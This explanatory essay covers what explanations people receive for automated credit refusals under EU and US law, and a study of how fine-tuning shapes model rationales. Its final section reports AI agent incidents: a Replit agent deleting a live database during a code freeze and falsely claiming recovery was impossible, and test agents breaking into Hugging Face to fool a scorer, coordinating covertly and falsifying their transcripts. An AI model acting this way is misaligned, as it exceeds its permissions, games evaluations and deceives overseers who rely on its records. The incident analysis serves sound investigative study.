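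The reply also leaves out how sanctions affect what people say afterwards. A lawyer can question a witness about gaps in her story, and the witness knows that lying under oath could send her to prison. This gives the court some reason to believe her. A model faces no such penalty for a false answer. But the difference matters less for honest mistakes. The people who chose stockings weren't lying, so a threat of prison wouldn't have helped them remember why they chose the right-hand pair.

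### Three jobs of a reason

Much of the disagreement comes from asking whether human and machine reasons are equally good without saying for what purpose. When the loan officer says "your savings were too small", she reports what caused her decision. She also offers a justification that others can examine, and she commits to treating similar applicants the same way.

A bank officer's reason and a model's rationale can both misstate what caused a decision. The bank can check the model's more thoroughly because it can rerun the application with a different postcode, whereas an officer would remember the first version. Doshi-Velez and Kortz count this reproducibility among the strengths of AI. Sending out the rationale under the bank's name doesn't make it more accurate, so the bank has to run the test.

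The case for holding people and machines to the same standard is strongest for justifications, because a justification can be sound whoever wrote it. If a judge finds a precedent only after making up his mind, an appeal court can still examine whether the precedent supports the ruling. Similarly, the bank's analysts can check whether people with small savings default more often, even if a language model wrote the argument.

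Somebody also has to act when a justification fails. If the applicant shows that the balance was out of date, a model may write that she is right, but the refusal stands unless the bank has authorized the model to reverse it. When the bank adopts the model's rationale, it takes on the duty to defend or withdraw the decision.

People and models differ most in whether giving a reason commits them to acting on it. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that giving a reason often prompts people to think and act in ways that confirm it. Savings may have had nothing to do with the officer's first refusal, but after giving them as the reason, she may apply the same reason to the next applicant. Her statement would then be a better guide to her later decisions than to the first. Peters thinks the parity argument overlooks this effect and so underestimates human transparency.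 He also warns that AI explanations may mislead people into expecting the same self-regulation from a machine.

A language model that gives the same reason will normally assess the next application with no record of it. The bank could add earlier reasons to the prompt, but it would still have to check that the model followed them.

The bank can make the commitment itself. Suppose it tells applicants that it refuses anyone whose savings would cover less than six months of repayments. To know whether this is true, it has to check the model's decisions about such people. If the model approved 300 of the last 1,000, the bank is not following its stated rule and must change either the model or what it tells applicants. A regulator can make the same check and penalise the bank if it changes neither, so the bank, unlike the model, can be an actor in Bovens's sense.

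Part of the parity argument is right. A bank shouldn't have to describe every number in its model to justify a refusal, just as it has never had to explain what happened in its officers' brains. A rationale that may not reflect how a decision was made can still contain a justification worth examining. It is also sensible to base how much explanation is required on the stakes.

Courts' tolerance of unreliable reports from people is a poor argument for tolerating them from machines. Courts often have nothing better than a person's own account, and they can question that person under threat of punishment. A bank that chooses to use a model can keep the model's inputs and rerun the decision, so it has less excuse for relying on the model's explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kortz already recommend that designers store data from every decision so that others can reconstruct and probe it later, whereas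 the law requires people to document their decisions only in exceptional cases.

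## What must a company tell someone whom a machine has refused, and can it choose the answer?

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy. She asked how the firm had reached that result, and her case eventually went to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), sets out what a company in the EU must tell someone in her position, but it does much less to help her find out whether the company has told her the truth.

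### What CK could ask for

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It lets people see the data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Dun & Bradstreet had only calculated a score, while the phone company had refused the contract, so each could have claimed that the other should explain the refusal. The CJEU had dealt with this problem in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, keep or end a contract.

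Dun & Bradstreet told CK her score and said that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. An Austrian court decided in October 2019 that this did not let her understand how the firm had arrived at the score. The firm disclosed nothing more. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, found that the firm had already told her enough, so CK went to court again. In 2022 the Vienna court hearing her case asked the CJEU what the firm had to disclose.

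The CJEU held that CK has "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used. The Court's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she should learn how the company used that data. The company must give this explanation even if the calculation is complicated. It must also keep the explanation short and clear, because the main purpose is to let her respond to and contest the decision.

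For the same reason, the company can't simply hand over the algorithm. The Court held that neither a page of formulae nor a description of every step the computer took would be concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if CK's data had been different. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues had recommended giving refused applicants this kind of statement, called a counterfactual explanation.

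Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal one. The CJEU ruled that a country can't rule out access in advance like this. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment, points out that consumers still have no right to get the weightings directly from the agency.

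### How could anyone check the explanation?

The Vienna court suspected that Dun & Bradstreet had given CK untrue information. The score the company sent her suggested very good credit standing, yet the actual assessment was that she couldn't afford €10 a month. The court worried that the right to an explanation would be worthless if companies could give false ones without anyone being able to tell.

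It had therefore asked an expert what CK would need. The expert listed the data about her, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted the firm to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

An invented example shows why other people's scores matter. Suppose a lender rates applicants from 0 to 1 on three factors and approves anyone who scores at least 50:

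Score = 50 × income + 20 × time at address + 30 × repayment record

An applicant with ratings of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5 scores 20 + 4 + 15 = 39, so the lender refuses her. Now suppose the lender falsely tells her that the weights are 20, 30 and 50. She works out 8 + 6 + 25 and also gets 39. She has her own data, a formula and her correct score, but she can't tell that the weights are false.

Another applicant has ratings of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Under the real formula he scores 56, and the lender approves him. Under the formula the lender gave the woman, he would have scored 41. Anyone who could compare the two applications would know that the lender had misdescribed its rule.

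The CJEU confirmed that CK may check whether the firm's data about her are correct. If the profile behind the refusal differed from the result the firm had sent her, the firm must explain the difference. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list or give her a right to enough information to test the explanation herself. The firm must give other people's data and its trade secrets to the authority or court.

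The Vienna court had asked whether that authority or court should also verify what the company said. The CJEU answered only that the authority or court must weigh the competing interests and decide how much to disclose. An authority that wants to verify an explanation can probably do so anyway, since the GDPR entitles it to all the information it needs for its work. But somebody has to ask it to, and CK had an unusually good reason to ask, having received a favourable score that contradicted the company's explanation. Most people who receive a false explanation won't also receive such a score.

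The Court's demand for brevity makes this harder. A short explanation is easier for CK to understand, but many rules may fit it. Ideally, the company would give her a short explanation and give the authority enough material to test that explanation.

### When an employee makes the final decision

CK's right applies to decisions made by automated means alone. If a loan officer makes her own decision after considering a system's recommendation, the applicant may not have that right, even if the recommendation influenced her considerably.

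Article 86 of the EU AI Act is meant to cover some of these cases. It applies to certain systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. If an organisation uses such a system's output to make a decision that seriously harms someone's interests, it must, if that person asks, clearly and meaningfully explain the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the person such a right.

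The system's role may be hard to establish. A bank can look up what the system recommended, but it may have to rely on the officer's account of how much attention she paid to the recommendation, and the stocking experiment suggests that she may not know. The bank's records could provide better evidence, such as how often officers overrule the system and how long they spend on each application.

The timing is also unclear. The EU amended the Act with a package known as the Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review that month, reports that the package postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses such as credit scoring.

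Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so a refused applicant might argue that the article has applied since August 2026, when most of the Act took effect. A bank might reply that Article 86 concerns only high-risk systems, and that the rules for those systems do not yet apply. Until a court or the European Commission settles this, an applicant has a firmer claim under the GDPR if no human took a real part in the decision.

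### American notices of refusal

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit for decades, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require this. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to meet its standards or that her score was too low.

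The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, publishes an official commentary on it. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires a lender's reasons for refusal to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must include every factor that was a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she won't see its relevance.

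However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" instead of telling her that she hasn't lived at her address long enough. Nor does it have to give any particular number of reasons, though the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help. An American notice can be much less informative than the explanation the CJEU requires, which must cover the procedure as well as the data.

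The commentary also says that if a computer scores an application and a person then reviews it, the lender's reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. If she passed the scoring and the reviewer turned her down, the lender can't cite a weak factor in her score unless the reviewer considered it too. This prevents a lender from picking whichever reason from the whole process is easiest to defend.

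A language model that reads applications and drafts decisions doesn't fit neatly into these categories, because it doesn't calculate a score from a fixed list of factors and isn't a person reviewing a file. But the bank must still meet the general requirement of accuracy. If it copies the model's paragraph about savings into its notice when the real cause was the applicant's postcode, it has given her a false reason, even if nobody at the bank knew.

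### The current state of the American rules

In 2022, the CFPB issued guidance on these rules, warning lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. In 2023, it issued further guidance warning them against ticking the nearest item on the agency's sample form if that item didn't accurately describe the reason.

The agency withdrew both in May 2025 in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It gave general reasons, saying that it wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so reduced the burden on companies, that it was cutting back its enforcement, and that companies had no strong claim to have relied on documents that weren't binding. According to a library entry for the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the agency withdrew 67 documents and did not dispute the content of any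 of them in the notice.

Lenders must still give accurate and specific reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, not from the guidance. But the CFPB is now less likely to act when a lender neglects it. The agency announced that it would limit its enforcement to what the law strictly requires and leave overlapping work to others, such as the Federal Trade Commission and state authorities.

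The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself, with effect from 21 July 2026. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the changes, lists three major ones in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. They concern disparate impact, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of them removes the duty to give reasons.

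The change on disparate impact may still make those reasons less useful. A rule has a disparate impact when it applies the same terms to everyone but harms a protected group. Suppose a lender truthfully tells an applicant that it refused her because of how long she had lived at her address, and this factor excludes far more applicants from one ethnic group than from others. Under the old regulation, she could have used that reason to begin a claim that the rule was discriminatory. Under the amended regulation's interpretation, the Act allows no such claim. She would have to show that the lender had discriminated in some other way, or rely on a different law.

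The courts may overturn this. Four organisations sued in May 2026, and Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026) reports that they did not ask for a temporary order to stop the amendments taking effect. Both sides will file arguments until January 2027. Two more organisations brought a second case on 29 October, which the law centre representing them announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The amended regulation was still in force in early November, according to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026).

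### Two true reasons for the same refusal

Even an honest lender that follows the American rules carefully has some choice about which reasons to give. The applicant in the invented example scored 39 when she needed 50. To find the main reason, the lender has to compare her with somebody. For each factor, it can calculate

shortfall = weight × (comparison rating − her rating)

and name the factor with the largest shortfall. The answer depends on who provides the comparison rating. Suppose the average applicant has ratings of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9, while applicants who only just pass have average ratings of 0.66, 0.25 and 0.5. The table shows the points that each would earn.

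| Factor | Her points | Average applicant | Her shortfall | Applicants who just pass | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 10 | 33 | 13 |
| Time at address | 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Repayment record | 15 | 27 | 12 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 39 | 63 | 24 | 53 | 14 |

The refused applicant's biggest problem is her repayment record when she is compared with the average applicant, but her income when she is compared with people who just pass. In the second comparison, her repayment record is not a problem.

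The official commentary permits comparison with either the average of all applicants or the average of those at or slightly above the pass mark. It also allows any other method that gives substantially similar results to either. The lender can therefore choose between "repayment record" and "income" without breaking the rule.

Both calculations correctly describe the formula, which is completely known. The first explains why she scored lower than most applicants, and the second explains why she scored lower than people who barely got a loan. The feature attribution method SHAP would give the same shortfalls as the first comparison if it used all applicants as its baseline, because this formula adds up its parts. The company could still choose which comparison to use if its model were simple enough for people to read, which some researchers recommend as an alternative to explaining complex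 models.

The lender has less room to choose if it gives more than one reason. Suppose it gives two. If it compared her with the average applicant, it would name her repayment record and income. If it compared her with people who just pass, it would name her income and time at address. She would learn about her income either way, but she would learn about her repayment record only if the lender used the average applicant.

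A counterfactual explanation, which the CJEU suggested, leaves the lender a similar choice. The applicant is 11 points short and would pass if her income rating rose from 0.4 to 0.62, her repayment rating from 0.5 to 0.87, or her rating for time at address from 0.2 to 0.75. Any one of these changes would be enough. Time at address has a tiny shortfall in both comparisons, yet staying where she is might be the easiest change for her. By choosing which change to mention, the lender could encourage her to reapply or discourage her, for instance by telling her to earn more.

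American law gives lenders little reason to worry about this choice. The CFPB's *Supplement I to Part 1002* (2014) explains that the Act protects a lender from civil liability if it follows an official interpretation in good faith. The National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor*, which discusses the 2026 amendments, says the protection lasts even if a court later rejects the interpretation, but considers the meaning of good faith one of the main uncertainties. A lender would presumably qualify if it used the same comparison for everybody, but might not if it picked whichever comparison gave the less embarrassing reason for each applicant. The applicant would have trouble discovering that it had done so.

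Regulators could require lenders to state the comparison behind a reason, as in "your income was low compared with people we only just approved". They could also require every lender to use the same comparison. That would stop lenders from choosing a reason after seeing the result, though it wouldn't make income the one true reason.

### When the explainer and the reader want different things

A company with a complex model has more explanations to choose from. The lender in the example had one formula and only had to choose a comparison. When a model can't be written as a simple sum, attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP may rank the inputs differently even with the same comparison group, because they calculate different things.

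Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, examined how often this happens in practice. They compared widely used explanation methods on the same predictions, checking whether the methods picked the same top features, ranked them in the same order and agreed on whether each raised or lowered the output. The methods often disagreed. When the researchers asked people who use these methods at work how they handle disagreements, they found that people tended to rely on ad hoc rules, such as trusting a favourite method.

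An engineer can settle such a disagreement by testing the system, but a refused applicant has no way to test it. The company can test it but may not want her to know the result.

A company's ability to choose its explanation is central to Bordt and colleagues' argument in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). They observe that the law usually demands explanations where the two sides have opposed interests. The applicant wants grounds to challenge the refusal, and the lender wants the refusal to stand. The lender chooses the explanation method, its settings and the comparison data. Because there is generally no single correct explanation to check these choices against, the applicant can't show that the lender chose wrongly. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for the law's purposes and that other measures would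 often serve them better.

A company can go beyond choosing among true reasons, since researchers have shown that explanations can be made to hide a biased rule.

The argument is convincing where the company controls everything and nobody else can see the model. It is weaker if a regulator has fixed the method beforehand, or can demand the model and calculate explanations itself. A regulator can prevent the company from picking whichever answer suits it, even if the question still has no single right answer. The CJEU's ruling helps because it requires companies to give disputed information to an authority or court. The American commentary instead accepts several methods and lets the lender choose.

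The conflict of interest can also be less severe than Bordt and colleagues suppose. A lender loses money when it turns away someone who would have repaid, so it has some interest in learning that her data were wrong. It has much less interest in revealing that its rule is unfair. Explanations are therefore likely to help applicants more in correcting mistakes about themselves than in challenging the rule.

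### Reasons that depend on the model's instructions

A company that uses a language model can also influence the reasons people receive through how it trains and instructs the model. Nguyen and colleagues measured this influence in an August 2026 study of three models with 9 to 12 billion parameters.

They gave two copies of each model extra training, called fine-tuning. One copy learned from everyday rules about fairness and cheating from online discussions, and the other learned from reversed versions that favoured self-interest. The researchers presented the models with 100 dilemmas. In one group, the model played an administrator who discovered that an unqualified person had won a post through favouritism and had to either process the decision silently or leak it to the person who had lost out. The researchers ran the dilemmas without special instructions, with a system prompt that encouraged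 following social norms, and with one that encouraged breaking them.

Two of the researchers read a sample of the models' rationales and classified the main justification in each, without knowing which version had written it. The table shows some of the results for Meta's Llama model.

| Version of Llama | System prompt | Most common justification |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Safety rules (40%) and moral principles (40%) |
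| Trained on reversed rules | None | Self-interest (85%) |
| Trained on reversed rules | For following norms | Moral principles (100%) |
| Original | For breaking norms | Self-interest (85%) |

Each percentage comes from only 20 rationales, so 85% means 17 of them, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance. The other models' results were less uniform. After Pixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, was trained on the reversed rules, about 65% of its rationales appealed to self-interest, though many of its outputs made no sense. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, changed less, and about 70% of its rationales still appealed to moral principles.

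The self-interested rationales often sounded respectable. In one dilemma, an employee called Dave was mining cryptocurrency. The original Llama chose to reveal this, while the version trained on reversed rules chose to claim that Dave was running a simulation. It justified the lie as protecting his privacy and professional reputation. Models trained on the reversed rules also justified withholding information as setting "clear boundaries".

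Nguyen and colleagues consider this more troubling than a confused answer. If a model gives vague or contradictory reasons for a harmful action, the reader can see that something is wrong. In a separate test of 1,819 responses, the Llama trained on reversed rules broke the relevant norm but gave a matching rule and action 63.4% of the time. A reader who checked only whether the reasons matched the action would have found no fault in those responses.

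The experiment's results make it likely that if a bank instructed its model to explain refusals in terms of affordability, the model would usually do so, whatever had caused them, though no one tested loan decisions. The results don't show that a company could change the reasons while keeping its decisions the same. Training on the reversed rules changed both the models' actions and their justifications, and the percentages for the rationales don't show whether a new system prompt changed the actions too.

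The bank might have innocent motives, such as wanting letters that are polite, consistent and easy to understand. Under Regulation B, though, affordability must have been a factor in the decision, and under the GDPR the bank must explain the procedure it actually applied. A regulator reading the letters would therefore need to see the system prompt and know how the bank had trained the model. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping records of the norms in the training data and the rationales, so that somebody can compare them.

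### What an applicant can do with a partial reason

An applicant may benefit from a reason for a decision even if it isn't the whole explanation. If the lender tells the woman in the example that her repayment record was the problem, she can ask to see it. Suppose it shows several missed payments that were somebody else's, and her rating should have been 0.9 instead of 0.5. Her corrected score is 20 + 4 + 27 = 51, and she gets the loan without needing to know the formula. The lender's choice of comparison did her no harm.

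This is the best defence of giving people selective reasons, but it depends on which reason the lender selects. If the lender had compared her with people who barely pass, it would have named her income. She would have found that her income was correct and might have stopped checking, leaving the error in her repayment record, even though correcting that error alone would have changed the result.

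She can protect herself by checking all her data, whatever reason the company gives her. In the EU, the GDPR gives her a right to see the data and have mistakes corrected, regardless of how well the company explains its decision. In the United States, the lender must tell her if it relied on information from an outside source. If it used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it, usually up to four. These disclosures give her a reason to look at her credit report even if the lender's notice gives a different reason for the refusal.

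There is some evidence that people who check their records can get mistakes corrected. The US Federal Trade Commission published a study in 2013 in which 1,001 consumers examined their credit reports with researchers' help. About one in four found a mistake that might affect their credit score. Of those who disputed a mistake, about four in five got at least some change to a report. Slightly more than one in ten of all participants saw their score change as a result, and about one in 20 saw it change by more than 25 points.

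Those are good results for people who complained, but we can learn little from them about explanations. The participants looked through their entire reports with someone to guide them, which is more than most refused applicants do, and they were not responding to a lender's reasons. To learn what the reasons add, researchers would have to compare applicants who receive them with applicants who are only told to check their data.

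An applicant has a harder task if she wants to challenge the decision rule as well as her data. CK was refused a contract that cost €10 a month. She won a final ruling in October 2019, a regulator took her side, and the disclosed score contradicted the refusal. Yet in February 2025 the CJEU sent her case back to the court in Vienna, which still had to decide what Dun & Bradstreet must tell her.

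## How far did agents' own words carry the investigation of real incidents?

CK had one score and a brief explanation to work with. When an AI agent (a system that pursues a task by running code or using other tools) causes damage, investigators may have much more: a log of its actions, the reasoning it wrote before acting, and the answers it gave when questioned afterwards.

### A deleted database

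In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything without his permission. The agent then deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

Most of what the public knows comes from the conversation Lemkin posted online. When he asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had found empty query results, "panicked" and run a command without permission. It also told him he couldn't restore the database, but Replit's restore function worked when he tried it.

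Lemkin could test the agent's claim about recovery by trying to recover the data, and Replit could look for the command in its logs, but nobody could check whether the agent had panicked. Language models learn from human writing, in which people who break something often say they panicked, so the agent could have said the same whatever had caused the deletion. Nisbett and Wilson's participants also gave the kind of reason that people usually give.

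The claim about recovery could have done more damage than the talk of panic, because if Lemkin had believed it, he might have abandoned data he could still get back.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced several changes within days. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and started work on a mode that would let the agent plan without changing code. Neither change depended on knowing why the agent had deleted the data. Without access to the live database, an agent can't delete it, whether it misreads a query or ignores an instruction.

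The agent's words may have contributed to one repair. Masad said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, and Replit would make it search the documentation automatically. That lack of access could explain why the agent was wrong about recovery. If so, its false statement helped reveal a fault, but only after Lemkin had shown the statement was false.

### What the logs showed at Hugging Face

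A much larger incident followed a year later, in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its logs and concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face did not know which model the agents used.

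Investigators also answered that question from records, without having to ask an agent anything. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and in its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI describes the match in its technical report on the incident.

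It was harder to tell from the logs why the agents had done it. The agents had been taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must break into a target program through a specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious. He was describing the agent's behavior, which could fit several motives.

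### What the reasoning added

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They drew on about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw chain of thought, and also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

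OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages on a shared internal server. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

The agents' reasoning revealed a mistake that helps explain the attack. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into their targets. They could have submitted those flags, so an investigator with only the logs might wonder why they went on to attack another company.

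The agents had read the research paper that introduced ExploitGym. They inferred from it that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. Many of them could not use it because their tasks were impossible, which ExploitGym's developers estimate is true of 30 to 40% of the target programs. The agents therefore looked for a way to fool the scorer, and hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face.

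As far as Wijk and his co-authors could tell, OpenAI wasn't running any such check. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had worked out.

A list of commands would not have revealed this false assumption, which affects what an engineer should repair. If the agents had only wanted the answers, OpenAI might have concentrated on protecting the answers better. The agents' reasoning suggests that the impossible tasks were also part of the problem, and such tasks could lead agents to cheat in other tests as well.

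To find out how common each motive was, the investigators had an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. A motive here means an aim that an agent stated in its reasoning, and an agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
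| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The system also assigned each agent a main motive, which was interest in the scorer for about 60% and interest in solutions or other agents' records for about 30%, so the July reports had some basis. Wijk and colleagues caution that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to inspect the labels carefully. The labels are therefore weak evidence for an exact split, though they are good evidence that interest in the scorer was widespread.

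The reasoning also showed that agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another accepted that the attack was out of scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A log of an agent entering Hugging Face's systems can't show whether the agent had treated them as part of the exercise.

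The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task, but they searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. Whether such reasoning counts as knowledge in law is a separate question.

A few agents held back. One decided not to take part. Another considered emailing a dataset's owner to request access, asked the other agents for consent, and dropped the idea when one of them objected that this would be manipulating a real person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human to what was happening, but none did. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

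### Why believe the reasoning?

Laboratory tests have shown that a chain of thought can omit the factor that decided a model's answer. The agents' reasoning was at least written before they acted, unlike the Replit agent's account of its panic. Many of the agents also worked for days on problems that required extensive planning, and a model is most likely to need its written reasoning for such problems.

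The agents also made little effort to look innocent in their reasoning. At least 20% of them showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, yet a search for agents planning to manipulate their own chains of thought found none. The investigators aren't sure why, but suggest it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought. If they are right, this kind of evidence depends on how the developer chooses to train its models, as we would expect from the experiments by Baker and colleagues.

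The agents' conduct also supports the motive they stated. Some agents near the end of their budgets ran experiments that might ruin their own scores, because other agents could learn from the results how the scorer worked. An agent that wanted only its own answer would have had little reason to take that risk. The investigators could also trace a message from its writer to its readers and compare each agent's reasoning with what it did next.

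The transcripts are much weaker evidence about what did not influence the agents. The investigators found many agents reasoning about how to get past automated security checks, but only rare, weak signs of agents trying to avoid detection by people. They acknowledge that their searches may have missed stronger examples, and even a thorough search could miss an influence that never appeared in the text.

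### Tracing 100 messages

An investigator also has to know whether she has all the transcripts. Wijk and his co-authors randomly sampled 100 messages from the agents' message board and had an AI system search the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action | 6 |
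| Found no agent | 1 |

From this they estimated that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. The transcripts captured less, a little over 90%, because many had gaps or ended early.

An earlier version of the same check had led OpenAI to give the investigators a larger set of transcripts. OpenAI had first supplied about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to their authors, they succeeded with only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that the first set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then provided about 1,200 transcripts, using a simpler rule that included any agent whose transcript mentioned the message board.

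Only with this fuller collection did the investigators learn that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their transcripts.

The tracing tested whether transcripts were missing, but not whether the recorded reasoning was true. OpenAI also supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so comparing them could not reveal anything absent from both. Hugging Face's logs came from outside OpenAI, and the investigators relied on timelines from both companies for some technical details of the attack.

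### Falsified actions

A record of an agent's actions is usually more reliable evidence than the agent's own account, but some of the agents had learned to falsify their action records. They could make a transcript show one command while a different one ran.

The investigators found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript gave the output as "SPOOFTEST". In its next reasoning step, the agent noted with excitement that the substitution had worked. Here the chain of thought helped expose a false record of an action, the opposite of what one would expect from the laboratory studies.

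All the falsified entries the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. Their search missed some known cases, so the true share is probably higher. Falsifications skilful enough to leave no trace may also exist, but Wijk and his co-authors think this unlikely because they would have expected to see some attempts of intermediate quality too.

Agents also tried to delete evidence that they had seen a flag too early. They could edit some logs in their own workspaces, but those edits did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI had recorded by a different mechanism. The investigators found no case of an agent changing an earlier transcript entry, though they could not rule it out.

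As far as their reasoning shows, the agents falsified the transcripts to fool the scorer, not people. That matters for judging their motives, but a false entry can mislead an investigator no matter whom it was meant to fool.

### The analyst and the missing witness

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens (words or word fragments), so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimated that this used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided.

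GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no case of it lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have detected one. They did find ordinary mistakes. One copy overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The AI analyst also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second AI review, it suggested that the first had, if anything, made the behaviour sound too concerning.

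Several of the published anecdotes are therefore one model's summary of another model's reasoning, and the investigators could not always read enough of the transcript to verify them. The investigators say that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but that they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI help.

The investigators had no access to the research model that had done most of the work, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The Replit case suggests that asking the model for its reasons would probably have produced little of value, so losing the chance to run experiments was more serious.

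The investigators could have given the model the same impossible tasks but told half the copies that nobody would check how they got the flag. If those copies had simply submitted their flags while the others looked for the scorer, that would have been better evidence of motive than any number of quotations. Karvonen's agent ran this kind of comparison on much smaller faults.

### What OpenAI's records added

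OpenAI published its own report on the same day. It mainly traces servers, accounts and credentials, and it goes back to May, well before the period the outside investigators studied closely.

- In mid-May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on the shared server. Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI observed activity on this early message board, along with internet access that the company had not allowed.
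- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 4 July, heavy use by the agents made the server unavailable. The investigation that followed found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it.
- On 7 July, after making some repairs, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. The agents that went on to attack Hugging Face began a new message board the next day.

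Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response, and says that the leaders of incident response did not recognise the significance of the agents' communication at the time.

These facts bear directly on the company's responsibility, and they could not have come from the agents' reasoning. An agent can explain in its chain of thought why it wanted to get into Hugging Face, but it has no information about why a member of staff let a test continue on 27 June.

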